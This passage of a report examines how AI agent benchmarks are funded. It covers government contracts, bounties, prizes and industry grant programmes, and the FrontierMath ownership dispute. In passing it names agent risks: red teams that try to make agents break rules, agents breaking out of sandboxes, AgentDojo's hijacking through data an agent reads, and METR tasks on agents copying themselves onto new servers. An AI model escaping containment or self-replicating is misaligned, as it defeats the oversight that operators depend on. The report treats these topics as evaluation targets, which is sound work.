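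ARIA plans to score utility, or how well an agent does its task, separately from security, or how well it follows the rules. An agent that refuses to talk to anyone is useless even though it leaks nothing. If agent A completes 80% of its tasks and follows the rules in 70% of sessions, while agent B manages 60% and 95%, which one is better depends on how much damage a leak would do. Agent C, which manages 55% and 90%, is worse than B on both measures, so it ranks below B however harmful a leak would be.

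Some participants will enter as "red teams", whose only aim is to make other agents break their rules. This should slow saturation, because the attackers can improve along with the agents. But an agent's score will depend on who else takes part that month, and it could drop because a clever new attacker has joined. ARIA intends to enter its own baseline agent and baseline red team. If it keeps these unchanged, results against them would be comparable over time.

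The budget is about £10 million over three years, but the first contract lasts one year and extensions depend on performance. ARIA will pay for time and materials in arrears, and may add payments linked to how many people use the Arena. The plan runs from prototypes in May 2026 to a full launch in October, followed by what ARIA calls "iteration and maintenance", with new challenges and upgrades. ARIA can add or retire challenges every quarter. The plan therefore includes maintenance and retirement from the start, which Reuel and colleagues list as the last two stages of a benchmark's life.

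ARIA chooses the Arena's challenges and may hire other people to design them, while the partner builds and runs them. The partner also has to defend the platform against agents that may try to break out of their closed environment, and against participants who may steal one another's code or enter many times under false names to distort the rankings. ARIA says it is willing to discuss protecting the partner from some of the legal risk, which is sensible because the partner has to invite attackers onto its machines.

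Everything the partner makes specifically for the Arena should carry an MIT or Apache 2 licence, which lets anyone reuse it, although ARIA is open to other terms. The partner keeps ownership of the tools it already had, and ARIA gets the right to use them for the Arena. If ARIA later changes partners, the new partner could take over most of the code but might have to replace or license any part that depends on the old partner's tools.

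ARIA also tentatively set aside £250,000 a quarter for prizes across the active challenges, and £1 million for a grand prize each season. Another part of the programme, summarised in *ARIA Scaling Trust*, gives grants of £200,000 to £2 million for open-source agents and components that everyone in the Arena can use. Open Philanthropy wouldn't let its benchmark grantees spend the money mainly on better agents, whereas ARIA treats the test as a way to improve agents, as long as they become more secure.

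Before choosing a partner, ARIA paid for short exploratory projects between December 2025 and February 2026. In one, which ARIA describes in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro's team studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and keep to rules for dealing with one another. Small studies like this are a cheap way to check whether an ability can be measured before building a platform around it.

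ARIA does not name the Arena partner in *Scaling Trust*, its description of the programme, and it is unclear whether the October launch is on schedule. If ARIA extends the contract for the full three years, it will end in 2029, and the Arena will need new funding at a time when it may have many users.

### Europe's private tests and America's borrowed ones

The European Union needs evaluations to enforce its AI Act. The law lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can then ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict access to a model. It sought contractors to help with this work in a 2025 call for tenders, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported on 2 May that the tender was open, and The EU AI Act Newsletter's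 *AI Office Tender* put its value at €9,080,000.

The Commission divided the tender into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and broader social risks. The work varies by lot, but the contractors generally hold workshops with the AI Office to decide what could go wrong and which results count as alarming. They then build new evaluation tools, which stay private to the Commission, and bring in suitable public ones. They also write a standard procedure and a template for reporting the results.

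The sixth lot is dedicated to agents. It pays for software, cloud computing and methods for running many kinds of benchmark, with a focus on complex ones in which a model has to act. The Commission is mainly buying testing infrastructure rather than a particular test. If the other contractors' tasks all run on the same system, the Commission can fix some faults once instead of five times.

In the forum thread on Open Philanthropy's second call, a reader complained that nobody could base a decision on benchmark scores. The Commission's plan partly addresses this complaint, because the contractors have to agree on thresholds that will guide the evaluations. Keeping the tasks secret could cause trouble later, though. A company that has to restrict its model because of a score will want to know whether the tasks were sound, and the Commission can't show it the tasks without spoiling them for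 the next test. The standard procedure might help, since the Commission could disclose how it ran a test without disclosing the tasks. The tender doesn't show whether the contractors have delivered a usable agent benchmark.

The American government has a clearer record of using benchmarks than of commissioning them. Its AI safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models on Cybench and LAB-Bench, neither of which it commissioned. It is unclear whether CAISI, the National Science Foundation, DARPA or the safety institutes in other countries have since opened a funding call specifically for agent benchmarks.

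### What the rules do to the work

Procurement favours organisations that already know how to sell to governments. DSIT bought both cyber ranges through a "dynamic purchasing system", a list of approved suppliers who can bid when a job comes up. Hack the Box also had to sign a letter on security. Bidders for the proposed £19.5 million arrangement would have needed a government cybersecurity certificate and a plan for handling sensitive official material. A security company can spread the cost of meeting such requirements over many contracts, while a small research team would have to cover it from a single contract.

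AISI's grant schemes differ in who can apply. The Challenge Fund is open only to researchers at academic institutions and nonprofits, but they can be in any country. The Systemic Safety Grants were for British research organisations, with foreign partners where appropriate. The bounty was the most open, as individuals could apply as well as organisations. ARIA will work with almost any kind of group that has a British base or is willing to set one up, and its costing form has a line for profit.

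Secrecy affects who wants the work as well as who can bid. Someone who writes secret tasks for AISI gets no paper or citations from them, so the government has to make up the difference in pay. The government also loses outside users who would find faults for free. Contracts can replace some of that help by requiring solvers and human baselines, but these mainly show that a task is possible and are less likely to reveal a shortcut that only a language model would find.

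Contracts take about as long to arrange as a foundation's grants. Hack the Box started work 90 days after bidding closed, SpecOpsInc after 83 days and Rethink Priorities, on its capture-the-flag contract, after 103. Open Philanthropy aimed for a little over three months. The Challenge Fund is slower, with up to 12 weeks for the first decision, 12 for the second and four between signing and starting. That makes 28 weeks, plus the time the applicant needs to write the full proposal with an AISI researcher. The contract figures leave out the time DSIT spent writing its specifications. A foundation with an open call largely avoids that work because applicants bring the ideas.

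ARIA's timetable was the most ambitious. Teams had 20 days to send a two-page proposal, and those on the shortlist had two weeks to write a longer one. But after its decision, ARIA allowed up to six weeks for signing the contract. A team that took all six weeks would have signed in late June at the earliest, when ARIA hoped to have a prototype almost finished.

Several of AISI's deadlines fall in March. GraySwan's first contract ended on 25 March 2024. In 2025, the bounty closed to new work on 15 March, and both Capgemini's contract and Hack the Box's original order ended on 31 March. This is probably because the British government's financial year ends around then and departments often can't carry over unspent money. Annual budgets suit products that a supplier can deliver by spring, but they are a poor fit for upkeep because nobody knows in advance when a task will break.

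DSIT can buy from the same supplier again, as it did with Rethink Priorities, but each purchase needs a new budget and usually a new competition. In the meantime, AISI's own staff have to maintain what they bought, though AISI has hired a contractor to maintain Inspect Evals, its public collection of evaluations.

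## Prizes, bounties and competitions compared with grants

AISI's 2024 bounty for agent tests held back most of the money until a task had passed review. Other organisations have gone further and paid only for results, sometimes calling the payment a prize. Some prizes go to the people who build the best benchmarks, while others go to the people whose AI systems score highest on an existing benchmark. In the second case, the organiser has to fund the benchmark separately. These contests can still keep a benchmark going, because each new round needs new tasks and somewhere to run them.

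### When it makes sense to enter

Unlike a grantee, someone who competes for a prize or bounty pays for the work first and recovers the cost only by winning. If money is the only motive, entering makes sense when

chance of winning × prize > cost of entering

For illustration, a team that would spend $300,000 on a benchmark and has a one-in-ten chance of winning needs a prize above $3 million to come out ahead on average. Open Philanthropy would normally give one team at most $3 million under its first call. Someone who spends $3,000 building a single task, with a one-in-two chance of acceptance, needs a bounty above $6,000. In practice both would probably want more, because few research groups can afford to lose $300,000 nine times out of ten.

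The funder can lower these sums by reviewing designs before anyone builds them. Suppose that a design costs $300 to write and half of all designs pass. Building the task then costs another $2,700, with a 90% chance of acceptance. The builder needs a bounty B such that

0.5 × (0.9 × B − $2,700) > $300

which comes to about $3,670 instead of $6,000. The overall chance of payment is slightly lower than before, at 45%, but most of the people who fail now lose $300 rather than $3,000.

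If ten equally good teams each spend $300,000 competing for a $3 million prize, the funder pays $3 million for one winner. A grant pays for one attempt at $300,000, and if half of such attempts succeed, a working benchmark costs $600,000 on average. The prize is worth the extra money only if the losing entries are useful too, or if the funder has no idea which team will succeed. If each team has a 20% chance of solving a hard problem, the chance that at least one of ten teams solves it is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). But each additional team reduces the others' chances of winning, which reduces the amount it makes sense for them to spend.

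### METR's price per task

METR, whose task format Open Philanthropy had recommended in 2023, ran a bounty for tests of potentially dangerous abilities, such as whether an agent can copy itself onto a new server. METR paid at least $300 for each hour it estimated a professional would need to complete the task, and up to 50% more for especially good tasks.

AISI later based its guide price on the hours needed to build a task, whereas METR counted the hours needed to solve it. Under METR's method, someone who built a ten-hour task in 15 hours would earn $200 an hour, and someone who took 60 hours would earn $50. This rewards efficient builders but also gives them a reason to pad their tasks. METR's detailed rules were largely meant to prevent padding. Time spent waiting for a computer didn't count. If a task repeated similar steps, METR paid in full for the first and might pay less for the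 rest. It might also pay less for steps that nobody had shown to work.

Builders could send METR a specification first, and METR promised feedback within a few days on whether it was ready to implement. They also had to find someone else to try the finished task, to catch ambiguous instructions and accidental shortcuts. METR expected this testing to be a substantial part of the work, and left the builder and tester to split the bounty.

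METR offered a separate bounty for programs with extremely tricky bugs, paying $60 an hour for putting the program into its format, with a minimum of $200. The payment could be much lower because the bug already existed and the contributor only had to package it.

METR also wanted variety. Beth Barnes of METR told one puzzle writer, who was considering making many similar challenges, that the price for each additional one would be more like $1,000. She had also asked what METR would have to pay to keep a finished puzzle out of any future training data. The writer had made it for people to play and would not sell it on those terms. An hourly rate may not compensate builders for keeping their work secret.

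METR paid out more than $100,000 in total. The smallest grant traced to Open Philanthropy's first call was $100,000, which would buy about 33 ten-hour tasks at METR's basic rate. It is unclear how many tasks METR accepted, or how many people built one and were paid nothing.

By 18 November 2024 METR had stopped taking submissions. *Pausing the Bounty* gives no reason for the indefinite pause, but invites people who want to build tasks to apply for contract work. METR may have changed its approach because a contractor can build ten tasks after learning the format once, while each new bounty hunter has to start from scratch and needs closer checking. METR had also used the bounty to look for such people, offering to fast-track good contributors through its hiring process. AISI, which thanked METR for its guidance, opened its own bounty in November 2024.

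### SafeBench rewarded work that others had paid for

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, opened a competition called SafeBench in March 2024, with support from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. It offered $250,000 for benchmarks that assess AI safety, as three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Nearly 100 entries competed, so the prize money averaged about $2,500 per entry. At $50 an hour, that would pay for building about three tasks at TheAgentCompany's pace of 17 hours a task.

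Few teams would build a benchmark for $2,500, but entering SafeBench could cost almost nothing because teams could submit a paper they had already published, as long as the benchmark had come out after the competition opened. AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an agent through the data it reads, won $50,000. Its builders, the company Invariant Labs and the university ETH Zurich, had already released it and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

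Cybench also won $50,000, though the Stanford group behind it already had an Open Philanthropy grant almost 60 times as large. The prize can't have led to Cybench's best-known use, because the British and American safety institutes had used it months before it won. CVE-Bench won $20,000 and was the only other winner that clearly tests agents.

SafeBench did more to draw attention to good benchmarks than to fund them. Invariant Labs publicised AgentDojo's win, and Stanford's law school did the same for Cybench in *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. A shortlist of eight also helps testers who don't have time to read a hundred papers. But the competition probably did little to get new benchmarks built, unless the hope of winning persuaded some teams to start or finish a project.

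The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come of progress on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. The organisers also required entries to separate safety from general ability, because they did not want to encourage more capable AI. They asked for public code and data by default, with case-by-case decisions about dangerous material. The criteria did not include a plan for upkeep, and winners had no obligation to maintain their benchmarks.

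### How ARC Prize pays for new tasks

ARC Prize is the best-known contest for high scores on a benchmark. In its first two puzzle sets, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that links each pair, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, tests agents in interactive environments, where they have to explore and work out the goal for themselves.

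*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the new version, gives the contest's history. The first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. Lab42, a Swiss AI laboratory, ran two more with $100,000 each. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation then raised the prize money to over $1 million in 2024 and drew 1,430 teams, followed by 1,455 in 2025. The prize money had grown about fiftyfold in five years, but the number of teams had grown by only 60%. Many people evidently enter for the challenge or the reputation, although a larger prize may attract more serious teams.

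Most of the advertised prize money goes unpaid unless someone reaches a very high score. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) divides that year's $1 million ARC Prize into a grand prize of $700,000 for 85% accuracy on the private tasks, $125,000 in guaranteed awards and $175,000 for other achievements. The best team scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists awards totalling less than $140,000, or about $95 per team.

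A large prize has a low expected cost if nobody is likely to win it. If the $700,000 grand prize had a 10% chance of being won that year, its expected cost was $70,000, or $195,000 with the guaranteed awards included. The funder still has to be able to pay the full amount if a team succeeds. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* again offers $700,000, this time for a perfect score, and carries the prize over to the next contest if nobody wins it. The results are due on 4 December.

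None of this prize money pays for the puzzles. For 2025 the foundation needed 240 unseen tasks, half for scores during the contest and half for the final ranking. It had between two and ten people attempt each task and kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved. While the contest was still running, staff were already building hundreds of environments for ARC-AGI-3. Sponsors and a grant from Andreessen Horowitz support the foundation, and the competition website Kaggle runs the entries. The contest gives donors a reason to contribute every year and gives staff a deadline for new tasks, but the foundation also needs a budget for writing those tasks, and it is unclear how large that budget is.

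Staff who have to prepare another round also have a reason to look for problems in the last one. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified the puzzle colours when given only numbers and no mention of ARC, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. They argue that good benchmarks need people who are committed, year after year, to finding flaws and adapting, and they promise to run the contest annually until somebody publishes a solution that beats it.

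The contest has been less successful at getting well-funded companies to share their work. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) counts at least seven attempts on the benchmark by organisations with more than $1 million in funding, and reports that some start-ups changed their research plans to beat it. But winners have to publish their code, and the foundation concluded that its smaller prizes weren't enough to persuade such companies to do so. For them, the entry condition has another term:

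chance of winning × prize > cost of entering + value of keeping the method secret

A start-up won't give away a method for $50,000 if the method is worth $1 million to its investors. The 2026 contest offers another $75,000 to teams that publish before two milestone dates. This should work best for academics and individuals, who have less to lose by sharing early.

ARC Prize also cuts off internet access during scoring, so contestants can't use commercial models that run on their makers' servers, and the winning score doesn't measure what the best AI can do. In late 2025 a program from the company Poetiq, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $31 a task, while the contest winner scored 24% at 20 cents a task. The two were probably scored on different sets of hidden tasks, and newer systems have since beaten both scores.

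Some funders may also not want to pay for high scores at all. One of ARC Prize's stated goals is to accelerate the discovery of artificial general intelligence. A funder that shares Open Philanthropy's worries about acceleration would have little reason to sponsor this kind of contest.

### A government contest on real software

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a far more expensive contest between 2023 and 2025. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prizes at $29.5 million, more than Open Philanthropy spent on its entire first benchmark call. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the health agency committed $20 million to prizes and getting the technology into use.

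The organisers paid out about $21 million before the final, which was worth $8.5 million. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that each of the seven finalists also got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial AI models. The cash averages about $700,000 for each of the 42 teams that entered, compared with $2,500 for SafeBench. Because so much of the money was paid before the final, the contest worked partly like a series of grants that got larger as the weaker teams dropped out.

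DARPA needed a benchmark before it could award the prizes, so the organisers planted 63 flaws in well-known programs, most of them made by hand so that the AI models wouldn't have seen them in training. More than a hundred organisations collaborated on the contest. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the finalists spent $359,000 on computing and models. The average is based on that spending and excludes the cost of the prizes, the planted flaws and the two years of work on the systems.

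The organisers used the semifinal to improve the test. In that round, a team got credit for fixing a flaw only if it had first demonstrated the flaw itself, which was unfair to systems that were good at repairs but bad at searching. In the final, the organisers checked each repair against demonstrations from all the teams. They also held three unscored rounds beforehand. Even so, they had to correct the results afterwards, because they had first counted 70 planted flaws instead of 63. The correction alone raised the finalists' combined success rate at finding planted flaws from 77% to 86%.

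The study by Zhang and colleagues is unusually detailed for research on an innovation prize, because they had access to every finalist's code and the contest's own records. Some of the researchers organised or competed in the contest, and the winning team helped pay for the study. They found that the ranking reflected engineering and strategy as much as technical ability. Several systems crashed or stopped working partway through, and one lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in how it submitted them. A system that only applied standard techniques, but did so reliably, would have come in the top three.

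This is acceptable for a funder that wants a tool that works under pressure. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to know which methods are best, because the contest's logs were mainly for monitoring and scoring, and Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a method was weak or its program was broken.

DARPA promised to publish the challenges and the software for running them, and the finalists agreed to release their systems. This gives the public a substantial benchmark, with the usual problem of upkeep. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams to build their technology into real critical software, but announced no comparable sum for keeping the challenges up to date.

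### The cost of deciding who gets paid

A funder that pays only for good work has to check all the work, including what it rejects. The cost of one accepted task is therefore

bounty + cost of reviewing one submission / share of submissions accepted

If the bounty is $3,000, each review costs $800 and the funder accepts one submission in four (again, illustrative figures), each accepted task costs $6,200, more than half of which goes on review.

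Automatic checks are much cheaper but can let bad work through. Zhang and colleagues had two AI programs repair software flaws from the contest: Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple repair agent taken from the winning team's system. Of the repairs that passed every automatic check, experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the software did. Running the models cost $120 and $222, while checking the repairs took a person-week for each program. A scheme that relied on automatic checks would have paid for a lot of faulty work, while expert review would have cost far more than producing the repairs. Builders can now also use AI to write plausible benchmark tasks at very little cost. If this brings in more submissions of lower quality, a smaller share will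 be accepted and review will take up a larger share of the total cost.

Organisers also need a way to end disputes, and some do this by reserving the final decision for themselves. METR made its time estimates at its own discretion. ARC Prize awards prizes at its "sole discretion" and may give more or fewer than it advertised. In a question-writing contest sponsored by the data company Scale AI, the organisers judged the entries and their decisions were final, according to the terms published by the Center for AI Safety. These rules make entering riskier. A builder who thinks METR might value a ten-hour task at only six hours has to plan for $1,800 instead of $3,000. An organiser can reduce this uncertainty by publishing accepted examples and its reasons for rejecting others, though it can't show many examples if the tasks are secret.

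Some builders can't collect a prize or bounty even if they succeed. METR warned that it might not be able to pay people with bank accounts in countries under US sanctions, or people in the United States on visas that don't permit paid work. The visa restriction could affect many foreign students, and students are among the people most likely to build benchmark tasks. A university can usually employ these students under a grant.

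### Which payment suits which work

| Scheme | What earned the money | Prizes or payments | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR task bounty | An accepted task | Over $100,000 in all | Unclear |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | One of the best finished benchmarks | $250,000 | Nearly 100 |
| ARC Prize 2025 | A high score or a good paper | Under $140,000 of $1 million | 1,455 teams |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–25 | Finding and repairing flaws | $29.5 million | 42 teams |

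Bounties work best for separate tasks that one person can build in days or weeks, such as a hacking exercise with a hidden flag. The buyer can specify what it wants, and a builder whose task fails loses a few thousand dollars' worth of time. Someone still has to make sure the tasks form a good benchmark together. METR wanted its tasks spread evenly across difficulty levels, because a gap in the middle would make an agent's progress look like a sudden jump. Builders can't see where the gaps are, so the buyer has to tell them or pay more for the missing tasks.

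Bounties and prizes are poorly suited to funding an integrated environment. TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks share one simulated office, which is of little use until all its programs work together. If ten teams each built an office to compete for one prize, users would probably adopt one and ignore most of the rest. A grant or a contract with payments at agreed stages avoids this duplication and doesn't require the team to find hundreds of thousands of dollars in advance. Once the office exists, the funder can offer bounties for extra tasks inside it, because builders no longer have to pay for the environment.

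Maintenance is the hardest work to fund by results, because nobody can specify a fault that hasn't been found yet. A funder could pay for each reported fault, as some software projects do with bug bounties, but a maintainer would still have to confirm the report, release a corrected version and retest older models. Paying a benchmark's original builders for each repair would reward them for leaving mistakes in. Careful updates that prevent faults would also be hard to reward, because they produce no visible result.

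Recurring contests come closest to solving this, because an organiser who wants another round has to repair the old tasks and write new ones. But the people who do that work at the ARC Prize Foundation need regular pay, not a chance at a prize, so the foundation needs core funding or sponsors who return every year, whether or not anyone wins.

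## Programmes funded by AI companies and other private donors

AI developers can afford to fund benchmarks and know better than most which abilities are hard to test, but they also want their own models to score well. How much this conflict of interest matters depends largely on who owns the tasks and who can see them.

### Anthropic's offer to outside testers

In 2024 Anthropic invited other organisations to propose evaluations for it to fund. It needed some of these to determine when a model had reached the next "AI Safety Level" under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter precautions for more capable models. *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* also covers tests of scientific work, software that lets specialists write evaluations without coding, and controlled trials of how much a model helps people, ideally with thousands of participants.

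Open Philanthropy had been willing to accept ten or twenty slow tasks with human judges. Anthropic preferred 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to 100 and wanted automatic scoring where possible, although it would still consider small, high-quality sets. Large automatic tests suit a developer that has to test many versions of a model. Anthropic advised teams to start with one to five tasks, run a model on them and read the transcripts, because a first attempt is often too easy or measures the wrong thing.

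Anthropic announced no total budget, only "a range of funding options" for projects at different stages. It reviews proposals as they arrive. Selected teams can get advice from its staff, including the team that finetunes its models. The advice could help teams avoid basic mistakes, but people who train Anthropic's models might also see a test before other developers do. The announcement has no rules about this early access or about who owns the finished tasks.

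It is unclear which evaluations the initiative has paid for. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of the research organisation's donors and clients, includes a small pilot of a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024 but doesn't connect it to the initiative. Anthropic's invitation was still online in October 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the company is still making awards.

### The AI Safety Fund

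Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also pay for evaluations together. In October 2023 the four companies, which had founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, started the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. The fund totals over $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

A shared fund gives each company less influence over the tests than it would have as the only customer. At first the companies also limited their influence by having the Meridian Institute run the fund independently. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, so the fund is now less independent of the companies whose models its grantees test.

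For the first round, in April 2024, the fund approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition. In *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Frontier Model Forum promised that the results would be public, but restricted the research to models that companies had already deployed. A grantee could build a test useful for the next model, but couldn't use the grant to examine that model before its release.

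The fund then held open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content, and received more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, who share more than $5 million, an average of at least $455,000 each. The announcement came in December 2025, 11 months after the last deadline.

Judging by their titles, four of the 11 projects involve benchmarks or evaluations of agents. FutureHouse's project covers experimental design, and Nemesys Insights' covers "ICS", presumably industrial control systems. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate a computer. FutureHouse and Illinois had already received Open Philanthropy grants. It is unclear how many of the four projects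 have released a benchmark.

### Snorkel AI's grants contain no cash

Snorkel AI launched its Open Benchmarks Grants in February 2026 and, in *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026), promised teams funding, expert help in producing data, or collaboration with its researchers and engineers. However, under its *Terms & conditions*, as they stood in July, grantees received services rather than cash, and the stated size of a grant was Snorkel AI's estimate of what those services were worth. The October expansion to $30 million again offers services and computing credits.

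Such an estimate can be well above what the services cost to provide. For example, if Snorkel AI charged $100 for an hour of expert work and paid the expert $60, $30 million of that work would cost it $18 million. A university team also can't use the services to pay a student's salary. But a team that can already pay salaries and lacks lawyers or doctors to write its tasks could find the services more useful than cash, because recruiting specialists takes time.

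Snorkel AI wants benchmarks with more complicated environments, longer periods of independent work and outputs that are harder to judge. One supported project, Agents' Last Exam, had more than 1,500 tasks by July, supplied and checked by more than 300 industry experts. Its target is 5,000. Another, SlopCode Bench, measures how the quality of an agent's code declines as the agent repeatedly extends it.

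By autumn 2026 the programme had supported more than 25 benchmarks, finished or in development. Snorkel AI says that AI companies cited Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science, OSWorld and Agents' Last Exam when they launched models that September. This is good evidence that these benchmarks are used, though Terminal-Bench and OSWorld were already well known before the programme supported new versions of them.

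A steering committee oversees the grants. Its members are five academics and an engineer from Hugging Face, one of the partners. One of the academics, Chris Ré, co-founded Snorkel AI. Another, Fred Sala, works at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which helped to develop two of the first six projects that Snorkel AI publicised. Snorkel AI doesn't explain how members handle proposals from their own institutions.

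Snorkel AI has a commercial reason to be generous, since it sells data to the developers whose models these benchmarks rank. A job advertisement copied by Jobverse describes a position in charge of the programme's "go-to-market motion", a sales term. The programme might shrink if it stopped bringing in business, though the commercial motive doesn't make the benchmarks worse. Snorkel AI can also end a team's participation at any time, and unused credits then expire, so a team can't safely rely on them for years of upkeep.

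Unlike most of the other programmes, Snorkel AI's offers help for existing benchmarks. Its "red team" looks for broken graders, leaked tasks and ways to cheat, reports the problems to the builders first and helps them test repairs.

### The Laude Institute works on its own benchmark

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, launched the nonprofit Laude Institute in June 2025 and committed $100 million to it. Its "Slingshots" programme gives computer scientists quick cash grants, computing power and advice, and can place engineers in their teams.

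Terminal-Bench was the first Slingshot. Mike Merrill of Stanford and Alex Shaw, a founding member of Laude's technical staff, led the work, and Konwinski was one of the advisers. Laude therefore did some of the work itself, which a foundation with only grant officers could not have done. *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now* (Konwinski, 2025) reports that the project went from an idea to an industry standard in 126 days. Anthropic's chief executive cited Terminal-Bench at the launch of Claude 4, days after the benchmark's release.

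Laude Institute's *Introducing Slingshots // ONE* (2025) lists 15 projects, six of which build benchmarks, including ARC Prize's interactive puzzles, a test of agents' ability to speed up real software, and BizBench, for office work. Other projects train agents with reinforcement learning, so Laude has no rule like Open Philanthropy's against spending benchmark money mainly on improving agents. Its only condition is that recipients "ship" their work as open-source software, a start-up or something else people can use.

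Laude has also continued to fund work that builds on Terminal-Bench. Its *Slingshots // TWO* includes Harbor, a framework for running agent tests that grew out of Terminal-Bench, and its *Slingshots // THREE* includes a version of the benchmark for scientific computing. Snorkel AI supports the scientific version too, as well as the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a harder successor. Terminal-Bench has therefore had several rounds of support in about a year and a half, while most benchmarks get one grant.

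Personal connections may have helped. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, leads Slingshots, and Ludwig Schmidt, who advised the Terminal-Bench team, sits on Snorkel AI's steering committee. People who know a benchmark well are good judges of what it needs, but a team without such connections could find continued support much harder to get. However, the second batch also included SREGym, a test of whether agents can fix cloud outages, built by a group led by University of Illinois students.

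Schmidt Sciences, which had paid for the SafeBench prizes and contributed to the AI Safety Fund, often works with other funders. In June 2026 it opened a call with Google DeepMind, Google.org, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation for research on the safety of large numbers of interacting agents. According to the listing in Granted AI's *Investing in Multi-Agent AI Safety Research*, projects could receive up to $1 million over one or two years. The funders put realistic testbeds first, which researchers need to compare results, although a testbed alone is not a benchmark. The call closed on 8 August.

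### Who owned FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is the clearest example of how a funder's rights can damage trust. It is close to an agent benchmark because Epoch AI lets models write and run Python code as they work.

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. Epoch AI published the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. It had asked for permission to name the company but had not yet received it. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3 and its 25% score on the benchmark. In its paper, Epoch AI now thanked OpenAI for its "support" but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems or had seen most of the solutions.

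*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew wider attention to the arrangement. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to prevent leaks, such as not discussing the problems by email. Many didn't know that an AI company was funding the work or that it could read their problems.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a slightly different account, in which the contract had required permission to name OpenAI publicly but had never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI had told only some of them, which it admitted was its own failure.

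Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since outsiders couldn't check it and companies sometimes train on data by accident. The promise also left OpenAI free to try several versions of a model on the problems and keep the best. If the true success rate is 25% and there are 180 problems, as in an early version of FrontierMath, the standard error of one score is

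√(0.25 × 0.75/180) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

The best of ten equally good versions would on average score up to about 5 points too high through luck alone. Frequent testing could also bring real improvement by showing researchers which training methods work. Other developers did not have this feedback.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or inflated o3's score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the result but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that its later results differed from OpenAI's, possibly because OpenAI had used more computing power, a stronger agent program or different problems.

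Epoch AI prepared a set of 50 problems for independent tests. OpenAI would not receive the solutions, but it would still own the problems and see the questions. The economist Paul Romer objected to this in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, because he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He had a point, since a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them, although this is slower and more expensive than being given the solutions.

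### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about company funding and access before they start work, and to tell the public without being asked. It now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result.

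Epoch AI also changed the ownership of its next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it alone owns. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot. The benchmark consists of problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI chose them. For each problem, Epoch AI writes a program, called a verifier, that can check a proposed solution. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly 334 places. A computer can check such a grid almost instantly, but finding one is extremely hard. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude.

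The problems have no known solutions, so Epoch AI had none to give a sponsor in advance. It sells access to the verifiers to anyone and uses the income to fund new problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for the project, OpenAI is the only buyer so far. Epoch AI doesn't depend on this income, which is fragile because it comes from a single customer. It also received $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which should make it easier to refuse a company's terms.

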